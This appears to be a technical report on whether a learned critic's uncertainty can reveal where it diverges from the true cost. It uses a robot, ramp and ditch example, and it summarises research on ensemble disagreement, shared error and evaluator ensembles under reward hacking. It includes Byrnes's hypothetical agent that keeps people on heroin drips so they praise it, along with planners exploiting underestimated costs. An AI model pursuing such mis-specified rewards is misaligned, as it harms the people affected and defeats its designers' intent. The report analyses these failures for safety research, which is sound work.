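# Can a learned critic's uncertainty show where it has diverged from the true cost?

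## What is a learned critic, and how can it diverge from the true cost?

Reinforcement learning and optimal control study how a machine can choose good actions over time. In both fields, a critic is a trained function that predicts the total cost an agent will accumulate from a given state onward. Researchers who use rewards instead of costs flip the sign and usually call it a value function. An agent can't simulate the whole future before every move, so it simulates a few steps and relies on the critic to estimate the cost of the rest.

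A critic learned from limited data is sometimes wrong, so an agent that picks the option with the lowest predicted cost will sometimes pick a bad option whose cost the critic has underestimated. One proposed safeguard is to estimate the critic's uncertainty at each state and keep the agent away from states where that estimate is high. How much this can help depends on where the errors come from, and on whether they are the critic's errors at all.

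### LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a well-known design that depends on a critic, but it leaves many of the parts unspecified. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs a startup, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). On its website, AMI Labs describes agents that use learned models of the world to plan sequences of actions, "subject to safety guardrails".

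In the 2022 design a perception module turns sensor readings into an estimate of the state of the world. A world model predicts which state will follow from a given state and action. An actor proposes sequences of actions, and a cost module gives each state a single number, which LeCun calls its energy and likens to discomfort. That number is a sum of two terms:

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$$

Designers hardwire the intrinsic cost, $IC$, and training never changes it. LeCun's examples for a robot include force overloads, dangerous heat and low energy reserves, and he also suggests social terms, such as a cost for human pain. He says $IC$ must stay fixed to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". The trainable critic, $TC$, predicts future values of the intrinsic cost.

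To plan, the agent estimates its current state, and the actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module sums $C$ over them. The actor then revises the sequence to lower the total, repeating this until it settles on a low-cost plan. The agent carries out only the first action or the first few, then observes the world again and replans. Because every module is differentiable, the actor can compute which small change to its plan would lower the predicted cost fastest. The critic therefore guides the search through its gradient, as well as scoring finished plans. Where gradients work badly, LeCun suggests tree search and other gradient-free methods.

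The critic learns from the agent's memory, which stores triplets of a time, a state and the intrinsic cost of that state. Each training step retrieves an old state $s_\tau$ and the intrinsic cost some steps later, then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and that later cost. The stored states can be ones the agent perceived or ones the world model imagined during planning, so the world model's mistakes can also enter the critic's training data. In this simplest scheme, the critic predicts one later cost. LeCun also mentions a more complex option, in which the critic predicts the expected discounted sum of future costs. The definitions below use this sum, which is the usual choice in reinforcement learning.

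In this design, another module, the configurator, can reweight the parts of the critic to direct the agent toward a subgoal, such as getting a nut onto a screw. The critic's output is then not a forecast of intrinsic cost, so it makes little sense to judge its accuracy as one. The configurator can also reweight the terms of the intrinsic cost. Comparing the critic with the intrinsic cost therefore assumes that the critic is being used to forecast that cost and that the cost's weights stay fixed.

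### The true cost and the divergence

Write $c(s)$ for the intrinsic cost of state $s$ and $\pi$ for the agent's behaviour, meaning the rule by which it picks actions. Let $\gamma$, the discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less. The true cost of a state is the expected discounted sum of the intrinsic costs that follow when the agent starts there and behaves according to $\pi$:

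$$J^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[c(s_0) + \gamma c(s_1) + \gamma^2 c(s_2) + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

If $V(s)$ is the critic's prediction of this sum, the divergence at $s$ is

$$d(s) = V(s) - J^\pi(s)$$

A negative divergence means the critic underestimates the true cost. LeCun's critic leaves out the present cost $c(s_0)$, which the cost module adds separately. This doesn't change the divergence, because the same known number is then left out of both the critic's estimate and the true cost.

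Suppose a robot has three possible states. In the yard, it spends power to hold its position, at an intrinsic cost of 1 per step. On the ramp, it rolls with its motors idle, at a cost of 0. In the ditch, it is permanently stuck, at a cost of 4 per step. From the yard, the robot can wait or roll onto the ramp, which always leads to the ditch. Let $\gamma$ be ½.

The ditch then has a true cost of 4 + 2 + 1 + …, which is 8. The ramp has an immediate cost of 0 and leads to the ditch one step later, so its true cost is 0 + ½ × 8 = 4. Always waiting in the yard has a true cost of 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is 2. Suppose the training data contain many steps in the yard and some in the ditch, where engineers once placed a robot to test its sensors, but none on the ramp. After training, the critic correctly outputs 2 for the yard and 8 for the ditch, but it outputs 0 for the ramp, whose true cost is 4.

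| State | Intrinsic cost | Critic's prediction | True cost if the robot waits | Divergence | True cost if it takes the ramp | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Ramp | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| Ditch | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Suppose the robot plans one step ahead. Waiting has a predicted cost of 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, and taking the ramp has a predicted cost of 1 + ½ × 0 = 1, so the robot takes the ramp. The true cost of that choice is 1 + ½ × 4 = 3.

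The intrinsic cost was right throughout. Rolling down a ramp is effortless, and the harm comes one step after the simulation stopped. Two steps of simulation would have reached the ditch and exposed the mistake, but simulation takes a lot of computation, and one of the critic's two purposes in LeCun's design is to anticipate long-term outcomes with as little simulation as possible.

### Where the errors come from

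The simplest cause is missing data. The critic's training data didn't include the ramp, so its output there depends on how the network generalises from other states. If the ramp resembles level ground on which earlier robots coasted at no cost, we should expect a prediction near 0. The memory in LeCun's design can have a similar effect when it interpolates between stored entries, because it gives an unfamiliar state a blend of the costs that followed neighbouring states.

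Bootstrapped targets can then carry an error from one state to others. A critic that learns only from observed costs has to wait for the future to unfold before it has anything to learn from. Many algorithms avoid the wait by putting the critic's own prediction for the next state into the training target:

$$y(s) = c(s) + \gamma V(s')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. The true cost obeys the same equation on average, with $J^\pi$ in place of $V$. Subtract one equation from the other, and a critic that fits its targets perfectly has a new divergence of

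$$d_{\text{new}}(s) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[d(s')]$$

So an error at one state passes back to the states before it, shrunk by the discount factor at each step. Once the robot has started to take the ramp, the target for the yard becomes 1 + ½ × 0 = 1. The true cost of the yard is now 3, so the divergence is −2, half of the −4 on the ramp. A discount factor of ½ halves the error at every step, but with the more typical value of 0.99, halving it takes about 69 steps. The simplest training scheme in LeCun's paper avoids this problem by using only observed intrinsic costs, but the agent also stores the critic's own outputs for later training, so the problem could still arise.

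A critic can diverge from the true cost when the agent's behaviour changes, even if the critic itself does not. The true cost depends on the agent's policy $\pi$, but the stored costs come from its past behaviour. While the robot waited, the critic's prediction of 2 for the yard was exact. When the robot switches to the ramp, the true cost of the yard rises to 3, so the same prediction is 1 too low. LeCun's design allows the critic to take the planned action as an input, but this only partly helps, because the cost still depends on everything the agent does afterwards.

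Searching for low predictions then concentrates these errors where they do the most harm, because a planner that compares many options tends to settle on ones whose predictions are too low. The sign of the error matters. If the critic had output 10 for the ramp instead of 0, the robot would have stayed away. If the ramp had in fact been harmless, the robot would have missed an opportunity and never gathered the data to correct the critic. A prediction that is too low draws the agent in, and the visit produces the data that would correct the critic, provided the agent can still use them. The robot can learn that ramps are bad, but only after it has fallen into the ditch.

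### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and calibration

An estimate of the critic's uncertainty is useful only if it concerns the right kind of ignorance. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to randomness in the world, and epistemic uncertainty is due to what the learner does not know. Let $G$ be the discounted cost of one actual run from state $s$, and let $\theta$ stand for the facts about the world that the learner is unsure of. The law of total variance splits the uncertainty about $G$ into two parts:

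$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid \theta)] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[G \mid \theta])$$

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty, the spread between runs that would remain even with complete knowledge of how the world works. The second term is epistemic uncertainty. Since $\mathbb{E}[G \mid \theta]$ is the true cost in the world that $\theta$ describes, this term measures the learner's uncertainty about the true cost.

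In the original example nothing is random, so all the uncertainty about the ramp is epistemic. If the ramp instead led to the ditch half of the time and otherwise back to the yard, where the robot then waits, runs from the ramp would cost either 4 or 1, and the true cost would be 2.5. A critic trained on a thousand such runs would output something close to 2.5. Its divergence would be almost zero, even though every run would miss the prediction by about 1.5. An alarm that reacted to the total spread would go off on this random ramp, where the critic is right. LeCun mentions that a critic could predict a distribution of future costs. By itself, such a distribution describes the variation between runs, so it doesn't show whether the critic has diverged.

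LeCun uses these words slightly differently. In a passage on the world model, he reserves "epistemic" for cases where the state representation lacks some information about the true state, and he lists limited training data as a separate problem. This report follows the wider usage, in which limited data are the central case of epistemic uncertainty. Missing information in the state is harder to classify. If the critic's input doesn't show whether the ramp is icy, the effect of ice on the cost looks random, and no number of further runs with the same sensors will remove the spread.

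Suppose a method attaches an uncertainty $u(s)$ to every prediction. The method is calibrated if its uncertainties match the actual errors. For example, among the states where it gives an uncertainty of 0.1, the root mean square divergence should also be 0.1. Whether they match depends on which states are tested. Suppose a test set has 1,600 states, and the critic is exact on all of them except a single visit to the ramp, where it is off by 4. The mean squared divergence is 16/1,600 = 0.01, and its root is 0.1, so a method that gives 0.1 for every state passes the test perfectly. But the planner heads for the ramp, where the error is forty times the given uncertainty. A method can therefore be calibrated on average without being calibrated at the states an optimiser selects, and the agent's safety depends on those states.

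### When the cost itself is wrong

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that the intrinsic cost, treated so far as the standard of correctness, may itself be wrong. He says nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a capable agent care about people. LeCun's paper offers only a few phrases on the subject, such as an agent finding it pleasant when nearby humans are joyful, so Byrnes guesses at an implementation. In his version, people label video frames for whether humans are joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a network on the labels, freeze it and install it as part of the intrinsic cost.

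Byrnes then imagines an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips so that they praise it endlessly. The frozen network might well rate this scene very highly. A critic that predicted a low future cost for the plan would be correct, in the sense that the cost would turn out to be low.

The critic can fail separately, because it has to generalise from past costs to plans unlike any it has experienced. Byrnes argues that planning makes this worse, because the agent searches for plans to which the critic assigns an anomalously low cost. The ramp is a small example of this. Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026) describes the two kinds of failure in this setting as failures of outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment holds when the reward function agrees with what the designers want, and inner alignment holds when the learned value function agrees with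 the reward that a plan will eventually bring.

In the notation above, let $H(s)$ be the cost that people would assign to the future that follows from $s$, if they could see it and judge it well. The gap between the critic and human judgement is then

$$V(s) - H(s) = \left[V(s) - J^\pi(s)\right] + \left[J^\pi(s) - H(s)\right]$$

The critic's uncertainty can only tell us about the gap $V - J^\pi$. Its training targets all come from the intrinsic cost, so when the intrinsic cost scores a situation wrongly, more data about that situation make the critic more certain of the wrong score. A large set of critics, each trained on plenty of scenes from the heroin ward, would agree with one another and be right about $J^\pi$. One could also estimate how uncertain the frozen network is about its human labels, but that network is a different function from the critic.

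Byrnes supports his case with argument and toy examples rather than experiments, and parts of it depend on his guess about the implementation. A commenter pointed out that the intrinsic cost would take the world model's internal representation as input instead of raw video. Byrnes replied that this might ease the problem with the frozen network but would not change the critic's problem. He also asked how a fixed cost can continue to use a representation that keeps changing. The division into two failures still holds either way, since it requires only a fixed cost and a learned predictor of it.

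A later essay, Byrnes's *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), adds a case where the error is in the critic. If a component of the reward function has never fired, it has had no influence on what the agent pursues. If no robot had ever been in the ditch, the critic's predictions would not reflect the ditch's cost at all. LeCun's design partly addresses this, because the agent can also evaluate the intrinsic cost on imagined states, but this only helps if the world model predicts a state where the robot is in the ditch.

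Byrnes also considered the obvious remedy, a penalty that keeps the agent close to situations it knows. In 2023 he saw "a kernel of a promising research direction" in it, but expected the straightforward versions to severely limit the agent's ability to learn and do research. By 2026 he was predicting that developers would reduce the penalty once it interfered with novel plans, which are the reason for building such agents.

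## What does disagreement among several critics measure, and what does it miss?

A common way to estimate a critic's uncertainty is to train several critics for the same task and measure how far apart their predictions are. The critics should agree where the training data determine the answer. Elsewhere, each critic generalises in its own way, so the predictions should spread out. The spread reflects mistakes that differ from critic to critic, but not mistakes that all the critics make in the same way.

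### How an ensemble of critics works

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the recipe that most later work follows. Engineers build $M$ networks with the same architecture and give each one different random starting weights. They then train each network separately on the whole dataset, shuffling the data into a different order each time. Five networks is the recommended default. If the networks are critics $V_1, \dots, V_M$, the ensemble's prediction at a state is their mean, and the disagreement is their variance:

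$$\bar V(s) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} V_m(s), \qquad D(s) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \left(V_m(s) - \bar V(s)\right)^2$$

In the original version, each network also outputs a variance, which estimates the noise in the data. The ensemble's total variance is the average of these noise estimates (aleatoric uncertainty) plus the spread of the predicted means (epistemic uncertainty). Only the spread of the means is meant to show whether the critic might have diverged.

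Bootstrap resampling, which is unrelated to bootstrapped targets, is an older way to make the members differ. Each member trains on $N$ examples drawn at random, with replacement, from a dataset of $N$. Some examples are drawn several times and others never, so a member sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their ensembles worse, and that random starting weights and shuffling the training data gave enough variety.

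Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, reached a similar conclusion with actual critics. Their agent learned to play Atari games with ten value functions, built as separate "heads" on one shared network. They tried giving each head a random subset of the data, but the size of the subset made little difference, so they gave every head all the data. They suggested that small initial differences grew because each head learned from its own bootstrapped targets. That source of variety disappears if all the critics share one target. They also warned that random starting weights would not supply enough diversity in every situation. They used the ensemble for exploration. The agent picked one head at random and followed it for a whole game, which took it into states where the heads differed, whereas a safety mechanism would use the same disagreement to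 keep the agent out of those states.

The robot described earlier can wait in the yard or roll down a ramp into a ditch. Suppose engineers train four critics on its data, which include no visits to the ramp. All four correctly output 2 for the yard and 8 for the ditch. For the ramp, whose true cost is 4, they output 0, 0, 1 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.25, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. Disagreement correctly identifies the ramp as the least certain of the three states, but the mean is 3.5 too low, an error seven times the standard deviation.

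An exact identity connects these numbers. At any state, the average squared divergence of the members equals the squared divergence of their mean plus the disagreement:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(V_m - J^\pi\right)^2 = \left(\bar V - J^\pi\right)^2 + D$$

On the ramp, the members' squared divergences are 16, 16, 9 and 9, which average 12.5, and the right-hand side is 12.25 + 0.25, also 12.5. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves the identity by writing each member's divergence as the mean's divergence plus the member's distance from the mean, then expanding the square. The cross term vanishes because distances from a mean add up to zero. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which applies the identity to teams of AI forecasters, credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994).

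The critics' average squared error therefore can never be smaller than their disagreement. If they disagree widely, at least one must be badly wrong, though the mean of their predictions could still be exactly right. Low disagreement puts no upper limit on the error of any critic or of the mean.

### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this means for systems that search for a good score. They study models that grade the answers of a language model, but the algebra carries over to critics if we swap high scores for low costs. Write each critic's divergence as a shared part $g$, identical for all members, plus an individual part $e_m$:

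$$V_m(s) - J^\pi(s) = g(s) + e_m(s)$$

Assume that both parts average zero over the states in question, that they are independent of each other, and that the individual parts are independent of one another with equal variance. Averaging the critics leaves $g$ untouched and shrinks the variance of the individual part by a factor of $M$. When we subtract the mean from each critic to compute the disagreement, $g$ cancels. So

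$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar V - J^\pi) = \mathrm{Var}(g) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{M}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var}(e)$$

Two hypothetical ensembles each have four critics, and each critic has an error variance of 1. Most of the error is shared among the critics in ensemble A and individual to each critic in ensemble B.

| Ensemble | Shared variance | Individual variance | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
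|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.8125 | 0.1875 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.4375 | 0.5625 |

Ensemble B's members disagree three times as much as A's, but the error variance of B's mean is about half that of A's. An engineer who picked the ensemble whose members agreed more would pick the worse one. The last two entries in each row add up to 1, as the identity requires, so among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, more disagreement always means a more accurate mean.

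Adding more critics to ensemble A would improve its accuracy only slightly. Its mean is as accurate as the mean of 1.23 critics with independent errors. With infinitely many members, that number would rise to just 1.33, because the shared variance of 0.75 would remain.

This comparison is between ensembles, but an agent has only one and uses it to compare states. Disagreement can still be a good warning if the shared and individual errors tend to be large at the same states. The algebra doesn't guarantee this, but it happened on the ramp, because all four critics lacked data there and so were wrong together and also differed a little.

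Afrin and Shihab also bound the harm from searching over plans. Suppose the agent compares $K$ plans and picks the one with the lowest mean prediction. If the mean's error has variance $v$ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the chosen plan's true cost exceeds its predicted cost by at most $\sqrt{2v \ln K}$ on average, apart from any constant offset that applies to all the plans. With 32 plans, this limit is 2.37 for ensemble A and 1.74 for ensemble B. On average, the chosen plan's true cost exceeds that of the best available plan by at most twice the limit. In simulations with normally distributed errors and 120 combinations of settings, the averages always stayed within both bounds. The loss relative to the best plan never exceeded 12% of its bound, so that bound can be very loose. Both bounds depend on the variance of the mean's error, including the part the critics share,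 and not on how much the critics disagree.

### Why predictions alone cannot reveal shared error

Could some cleverer statistic than the variance detect the shared error? Afrin and Shihab prove that none can if it uses only the scores. Take any function $\delta(s)$, and imagine a second world in which the true cost is $J^\pi + \delta$ and every critic's divergence is smaller by $\delta$. Each critic's prediction in the second world is

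$$\left(J^\pi(s) + \delta(s)\right) + \left(g(s) - \delta(s) + e_m(s)\right) = J^\pi(s) + g(s) + e_m(s) = V_m(s)$$

The critics can make the same predictions in two worlds where their shared error differs by $\delta$. Any quantity computed from those predictions has the same value in both worlds, so it cannot determine the shared error. Knowing that the critics are right on average would not help, since $\delta$ can be chosen to average zero.

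The four critics on the ramp show how this can happen. In the original world, the ramp leads to the ditch and its true cost is 4. In another world, it leads to a landing with a true cost of 1, so the ramp's true cost is 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5, which equals the critics' mean. No robot has taken the ramp, so the training data and the four predictions are the same in both worlds. The divergence of the mean is −3.5 in the original world and 0 in the other.

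The proof rules out measuring the critics' shared error from their predictions, but raising an alarm doesn't require measuring it. Knowing that the ramp's true cost could be anywhere from 0.5 to 4 would be enough. A learner that treated both worlds as possible could report that range, and a good ensemble would include some critics that fit each world. Whether ordinary training produces such an ensemble is discussed below.

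Measuring the shared error requires either an assumption about how the errors behave or outside evidence about the truth. For a critic, the costs the agent later incurs are such evidence, but they are noisy. On the random ramp from earlier, where the true cost is 2.5, four perfect critics checked against a single run would all appear wrong by 1.5 in the same direction. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the reference always looks exactly like shared error and leaves disagreement unchanged. Their remedy is to use two references with independent errors, such as two separate runs from the same state, and compute the covariance between the two sets of apparent errors, so that the noise cancels on average. In their simulation, where the true variance was 0.625, the estimate from one reference rose from 0.621 to 1.626 as they added noise, while the estimate from two stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

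Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured how much error a real ensemble shares by asking six language models to answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries would, and comparing their answers with real survey results. The models shared 58% of the variance of their errors. He then estimated the shared bias on each question from seven of the countries and subtracted it from the models' predictions for the other five. The average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129, as a proportion of respondents. The disagreement did not change, because subtracting the same number from every model's prediction doesn't change the distances between the predictions.

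Zerhoudi also found that disagreement identifies wrong estimates better when they are of the difference between two countries than when they are of a single country. He counted an estimate as wrong if it was clearly off by more than ten percentage points, and measured how often a wrong estimate had higher disagreement than a right one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 71% for the share of people in one country who chose an answer, and 87% for the difference in that share between two countries. About two thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled in the subtraction.

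A planner also compares options, so an error that shifts every plan's predicted cost equally does no harm. But the critics are right about the yard and too low about the ramp, and the robot acts on that difference. Even in Zerhoudi's data, about a fifth of the original error variance came from errors that the models shared but that varied between countries, and disagreement doesn't detect these errors. When he set aside the fifth of the comparisons with the highest disagreement, the share that were wrong among those he could judge fell only from 63.7% to 54.8%.

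### A test with five judges

Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles on 320 school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote up to 32 candidate answers to each problem, and five reward models from three model families judged them. Reward models are networks trained on human preferences to score answers. Because the problems have known answers, the researchers could check whether the chosen answer was correct without relying on another judge. They tried all 31 combinations of the five reward models and reserved 120 problems for the final test.

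Averaging all five judges raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points compared with using one judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced how much the score overstated the chosen answer's quality by 0.107, on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1. The decomposition predicts these improvements when part of the error is specific to each judge.

The researchers then compared the plain mean with five other rules, and none reliably chose better answers. With all five judges and 32 candidates, the mean picked a correct answer on 12 of the 120 problems. Three rules picked 13: taking the lowest score any judge gave, subtracting a multiple of the disagreement from the mean, and choosing weights to minimise the variance of the combined error. CARE, a published method meant to model the influences that judges share, picked 11, and using the best single judge picked 9.

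A difference of one problem can't show whether the penalty is useful. The test was also unusually hard, since only about 3% of the candidate answers were correct and, for most problems, all 32 candidates were wrong. Still, 44 of the test problems had at least one correct candidate, and the mean missed 32 of these problems while the penalty missed 31. That left plenty of room for disagreement to help if it had been a strong guide to where the judges were wrong.

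An earlier audit in the same paper suggests why it might not. Four of the judges, scoring answers from two small language models, were together equivalent to only about 1.5 judges with independent errors. This figure is uncertain because the reference was another reward model, and any noise in a reference counts as shared error. The rankings from two such reference models correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems and at −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of the models must be a poor stand-in for the truth on open-ended prompts.

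Afrin and Shihab report two further attempts that had little success. They derived a guarantee on the error of the selected answer that doesn't require well-behaved tails, but it was too loose to be useful when estimated from 80 pairs of answers. They calculate that a useful version would need around 100,000 pairs. In a pilot with three training runs, they also used disagreement to choose prompts for training a language model. The resulting models scored 0.023 higher than models trained on random prompts, but the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069.

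### What training does to disagreement

Afrin and Shihab take the shared and individual errors as given. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, examines how training produces them, starting with an example that has two regions. A fair coin is flipped once, and the result is hidden. In region 0, each outcome is a fresh coin flip, independent of the hidden one. In region 1, every outcome matches the hidden result. The learner trains only on data from region 0 and must predict an outcome in region 1.

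The learner has one bit of uncertainty, or 0.693 in the natural-logarithm units (nats) that Young uses. None of it is aleatoric, since anyone who knew how the hidden coin had landed could predict perfectly. No amount of data from region 0 reduces it, but a single observation in region 1 removes it entirely. Young's example shows that a common definition of epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data can remove, needs to specify which data. Besides aleatoric uncertainty, he distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can remove. The robot's uncertainty about the ramp is of the latter kind, because another thousand hours in the yard would not reduce it but one trip down the ramp would remove it.

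Young also gives a noisy version, in which outcomes in region 1 match the hidden coin only 90% of the time. The epistemic uncertainty is then 0.3681 nats, and the rest of the uncertainty is aleatoric. Ten observations from region 1 reduce the epistemic part to 0.006 nats or less. If region 1 is rare in ordinary data, say once in 10,000 samples, the learner needs thousands of samples before the epistemic uncertainty falls much.

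More of the wrong data can even increase epistemic uncertainty slightly. In a second construction, two hypotheses about a curve agree over the range of the training data and differ beyond it. As the number of training points grew from 2 to 32, the epistemic uncertainty about a point just outside the range rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. This is plausibly because extra data remove other sources of doubt about that point, so its value would better indicate which hypothesis is true. Young turns this into a test: if epistemic uncertainty falls significantly as ordinary data accumulate, not all of it needs data from elsewhere to resolve. The test was right in all 20 trials, but it requires a trustworthy measure of the uncertainty.

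His collapse theorem shows how ensemble disagreement can fail to be such a measure. It covers predictors trained on many tasks at once, where each task has its own hidden coin. These predictors do receive outcomes from region 1 during training, but the input contains no information about how the coin landed in the current task. They therefore minimise their average loss by predicting a 50% chance of each outcome. If training works, every member of the ensemble converges to this prediction, whatever its starting weights, so disagreement falls to zero even though the uncertainty about the coin is unchanged.

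Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy version to check this. The uncertainty estimated from their disagreement was 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 after 30,000, while the correct value was 0.3681 throughout. In an ensemble that represented the uncertainty faithfully, half the members would have predicted a 10% chance of heads and the other half 90%. Those predictions also average 50%, so the missing uncertainty can't be detected from the ensemble's mean.

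Suppose engineers trained several critics on data from robots at many sites, where some ramps lead to ditches and others to harmless landings, and the critics' input did not show which. Every well-trained critic would output the average cost of a ramp, so the critics would agree with each other but all be wrong at any particular site. Their outputs also wouldn't show that the outcome is uncertain, because each is only an expected cost. A network that outputs probabilities could show this with a prediction of 50%, although that number wouldn't identify the kind of uncertainty.

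The initialisation-noise theorem covers the opposite situation, where the data leave many solutions open. Young considers a linear predictor with more adjustable weights than data points. Gradient descent changes only those combinations of weights that affect the fit to the data. All other combinations keep their random starting values. Let $P$ be the projection onto these unconstrained directions, $x$ the input at which we want a prediction, and $\alpha$ the standard deviation of the starting weights. The variance among the trained members is then

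$$D(x) = \alpha^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2$$

The engineers chose $\alpha$, and it carries no information about the world. Doubling it quadruples the disagreement. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, the correct epistemic variance is $\tau^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2$. The ensemble's estimate is $\alpha^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2$, so it is off by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, which can be arbitrarily large or small. Young trained ensembles of 256 linear predictors, each with 60 weights, on 20 data points at eleven values of $\alpha$. The measured variance was typically within 2% of the formula for the ensemble's estimate.

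Under this theorem, disagreement still ranks the inputs correctly, although its size is arbitrary, because the factor $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ is the same for every input. Splitting the error as Afrin and Shihab do shows why. If $w_m$ are the starting weights of member $m$ and $w^*$ the true weights, the member's error at $x$ is $x^\top P w_m - x^\top P w^*$. The first term is individual to each member and has variance $\alpha^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2$, while the second is shared by all members and has variance $\tau^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2$. Disagreement contains only the first term, but here both variances grow with $\lVert P x \rVert$, the size of the part of $x$ that the data leave unconstrained. An alarm based on disagreement would therefore go off at the right inputs if someone could set its threshold.

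The identification limit is no longer an obstacle if we assume that the true weights vary equally in all the directions the data don't cover. Without this assumption, the critics could have large errors in some directions while hardly differing along them. Randomised priors, which add a fixed random function to each critic, are an attempt to make the assumption explicit.

Young notes that practical ensembles fall between the cases his two theorems cover, because engineers stop training early and tune the starting weights. Neither theorem therefore predicts how a given deep critic will behave. Evidence from ordinary neural networks is mixed. The more favourable evidence comes from *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025), which splits epistemic uncertainty into a part due to the randomness of training and a part due to the particular sample of data. On several classification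 tasks, training randomness made up most of the total, and deep ensembles captured it. This would explain why ensembles that differ only in their random seeds often work well.

Their theory assumes, however, that some setting of the network's weights matches the truth exactly and that enough data would pin it down. Young's two regions violate the second condition. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that networks in an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer when training introduces a bias. They trained ensembles on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left and is smooth on the right. On the left, the networks all smoothed over the oscillations in much the same way, and the misfit appeared in their estimates of noise, though the data had almost none. The researchers also trained networks on 20 freshly drawn datasets and found that their predictions varied more than those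 of an ensemble trained on one dataset. Bootstrap resampling, which is meant to imitate fresh datasets, also understated the variation.

Jiménez and colleagues advise treating such estimates as lower bounds on the remaining uncertainty. Young's linear case is an exception, because large starting weights can push the critics' disagreement above the correct value. An agent that relied on that disagreement would then be too cautious.

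### Would more varied critics share less error?

One objection is that these ensembles are too uniform. Members that differ only in their random seeds share an architecture, a training method and a dataset, so we should expect them to share errors too. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) supports this with a study of 82 image classifiers. For pairs of models with similar accuracy, it counted the images that exactly one of the two got right. The count was lowest for models that differed only in their starting weights, and increased in turn for models with different training settings, architectures, training objectives and datasets. Two models trained on different datasets, with accuracies of 76.5% and 75.5%, reached 83.4% together. The standard deep ensemble thus uses the weakest of these sources of variety. In experiments with reward models, members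 that differed in pretraining likewise shared less error than members that differed only in later training.

Training the critics on different data would help the robot if some of the data included the ramp. Suppose one of the four critics had learned from another fleet, whose robots had rolled into a ditch. The predictions for the ramp might then be 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the disagreement would rise from 0.25 to 3. But engineers who had that fleet's data could train all four critics on it, and the critics would then agree on the correct cost of 4. Withholding the data from some critics to preserve disagreement would make those critics worse. Resampling the original robot's data would not help, because the ramp isn't in that data.

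Using a variety of models also does less to make errors independent than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families as judges and found their errors so correlated that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small language models making rough numerical estimates tend to err on the same questions in the same direction, and that this similarity is not detectably greater within model families than between them.

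*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. A panel of four models from different families agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to none of 530 mathematics problems and 6 of 198 difficult science questions. On inspection, only four of the six counted as genuine errors, and in each the models had made the same questionable assumption, such as adopting the same convention in a chemistry calculation. So unanimous errors were rare, but a fifth model of the same sort probably wouldn't expose them.

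Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which may be why even different families share errors. Critics in a robot built to LeCun's design could share errors for a different reason. They would all receive their description of the state from one perception module and learn from one memory, part of which was generated by a single world model. If the perception module discards the signs of ice on the ramp, no critic receives that information, however differently the engineers train them.

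## Do Bayesian critics give better estimates?

On states without data, the members of an ordinary ensemble disagree by an amount that depends partly on how engineers set their starting weights. A Bayesian critic instead uses an explicit assumption called a prior, which is a probability distribution over the value functions its designers consider possible. They choose it before training. Bayes' rule then multiplies each function's prior probability by the likelihood of the observed costs under that function, and rescales the results to give the posterior. The posterior's mean is the critic's prediction, and its standard deviation is the critic's uncertainty.

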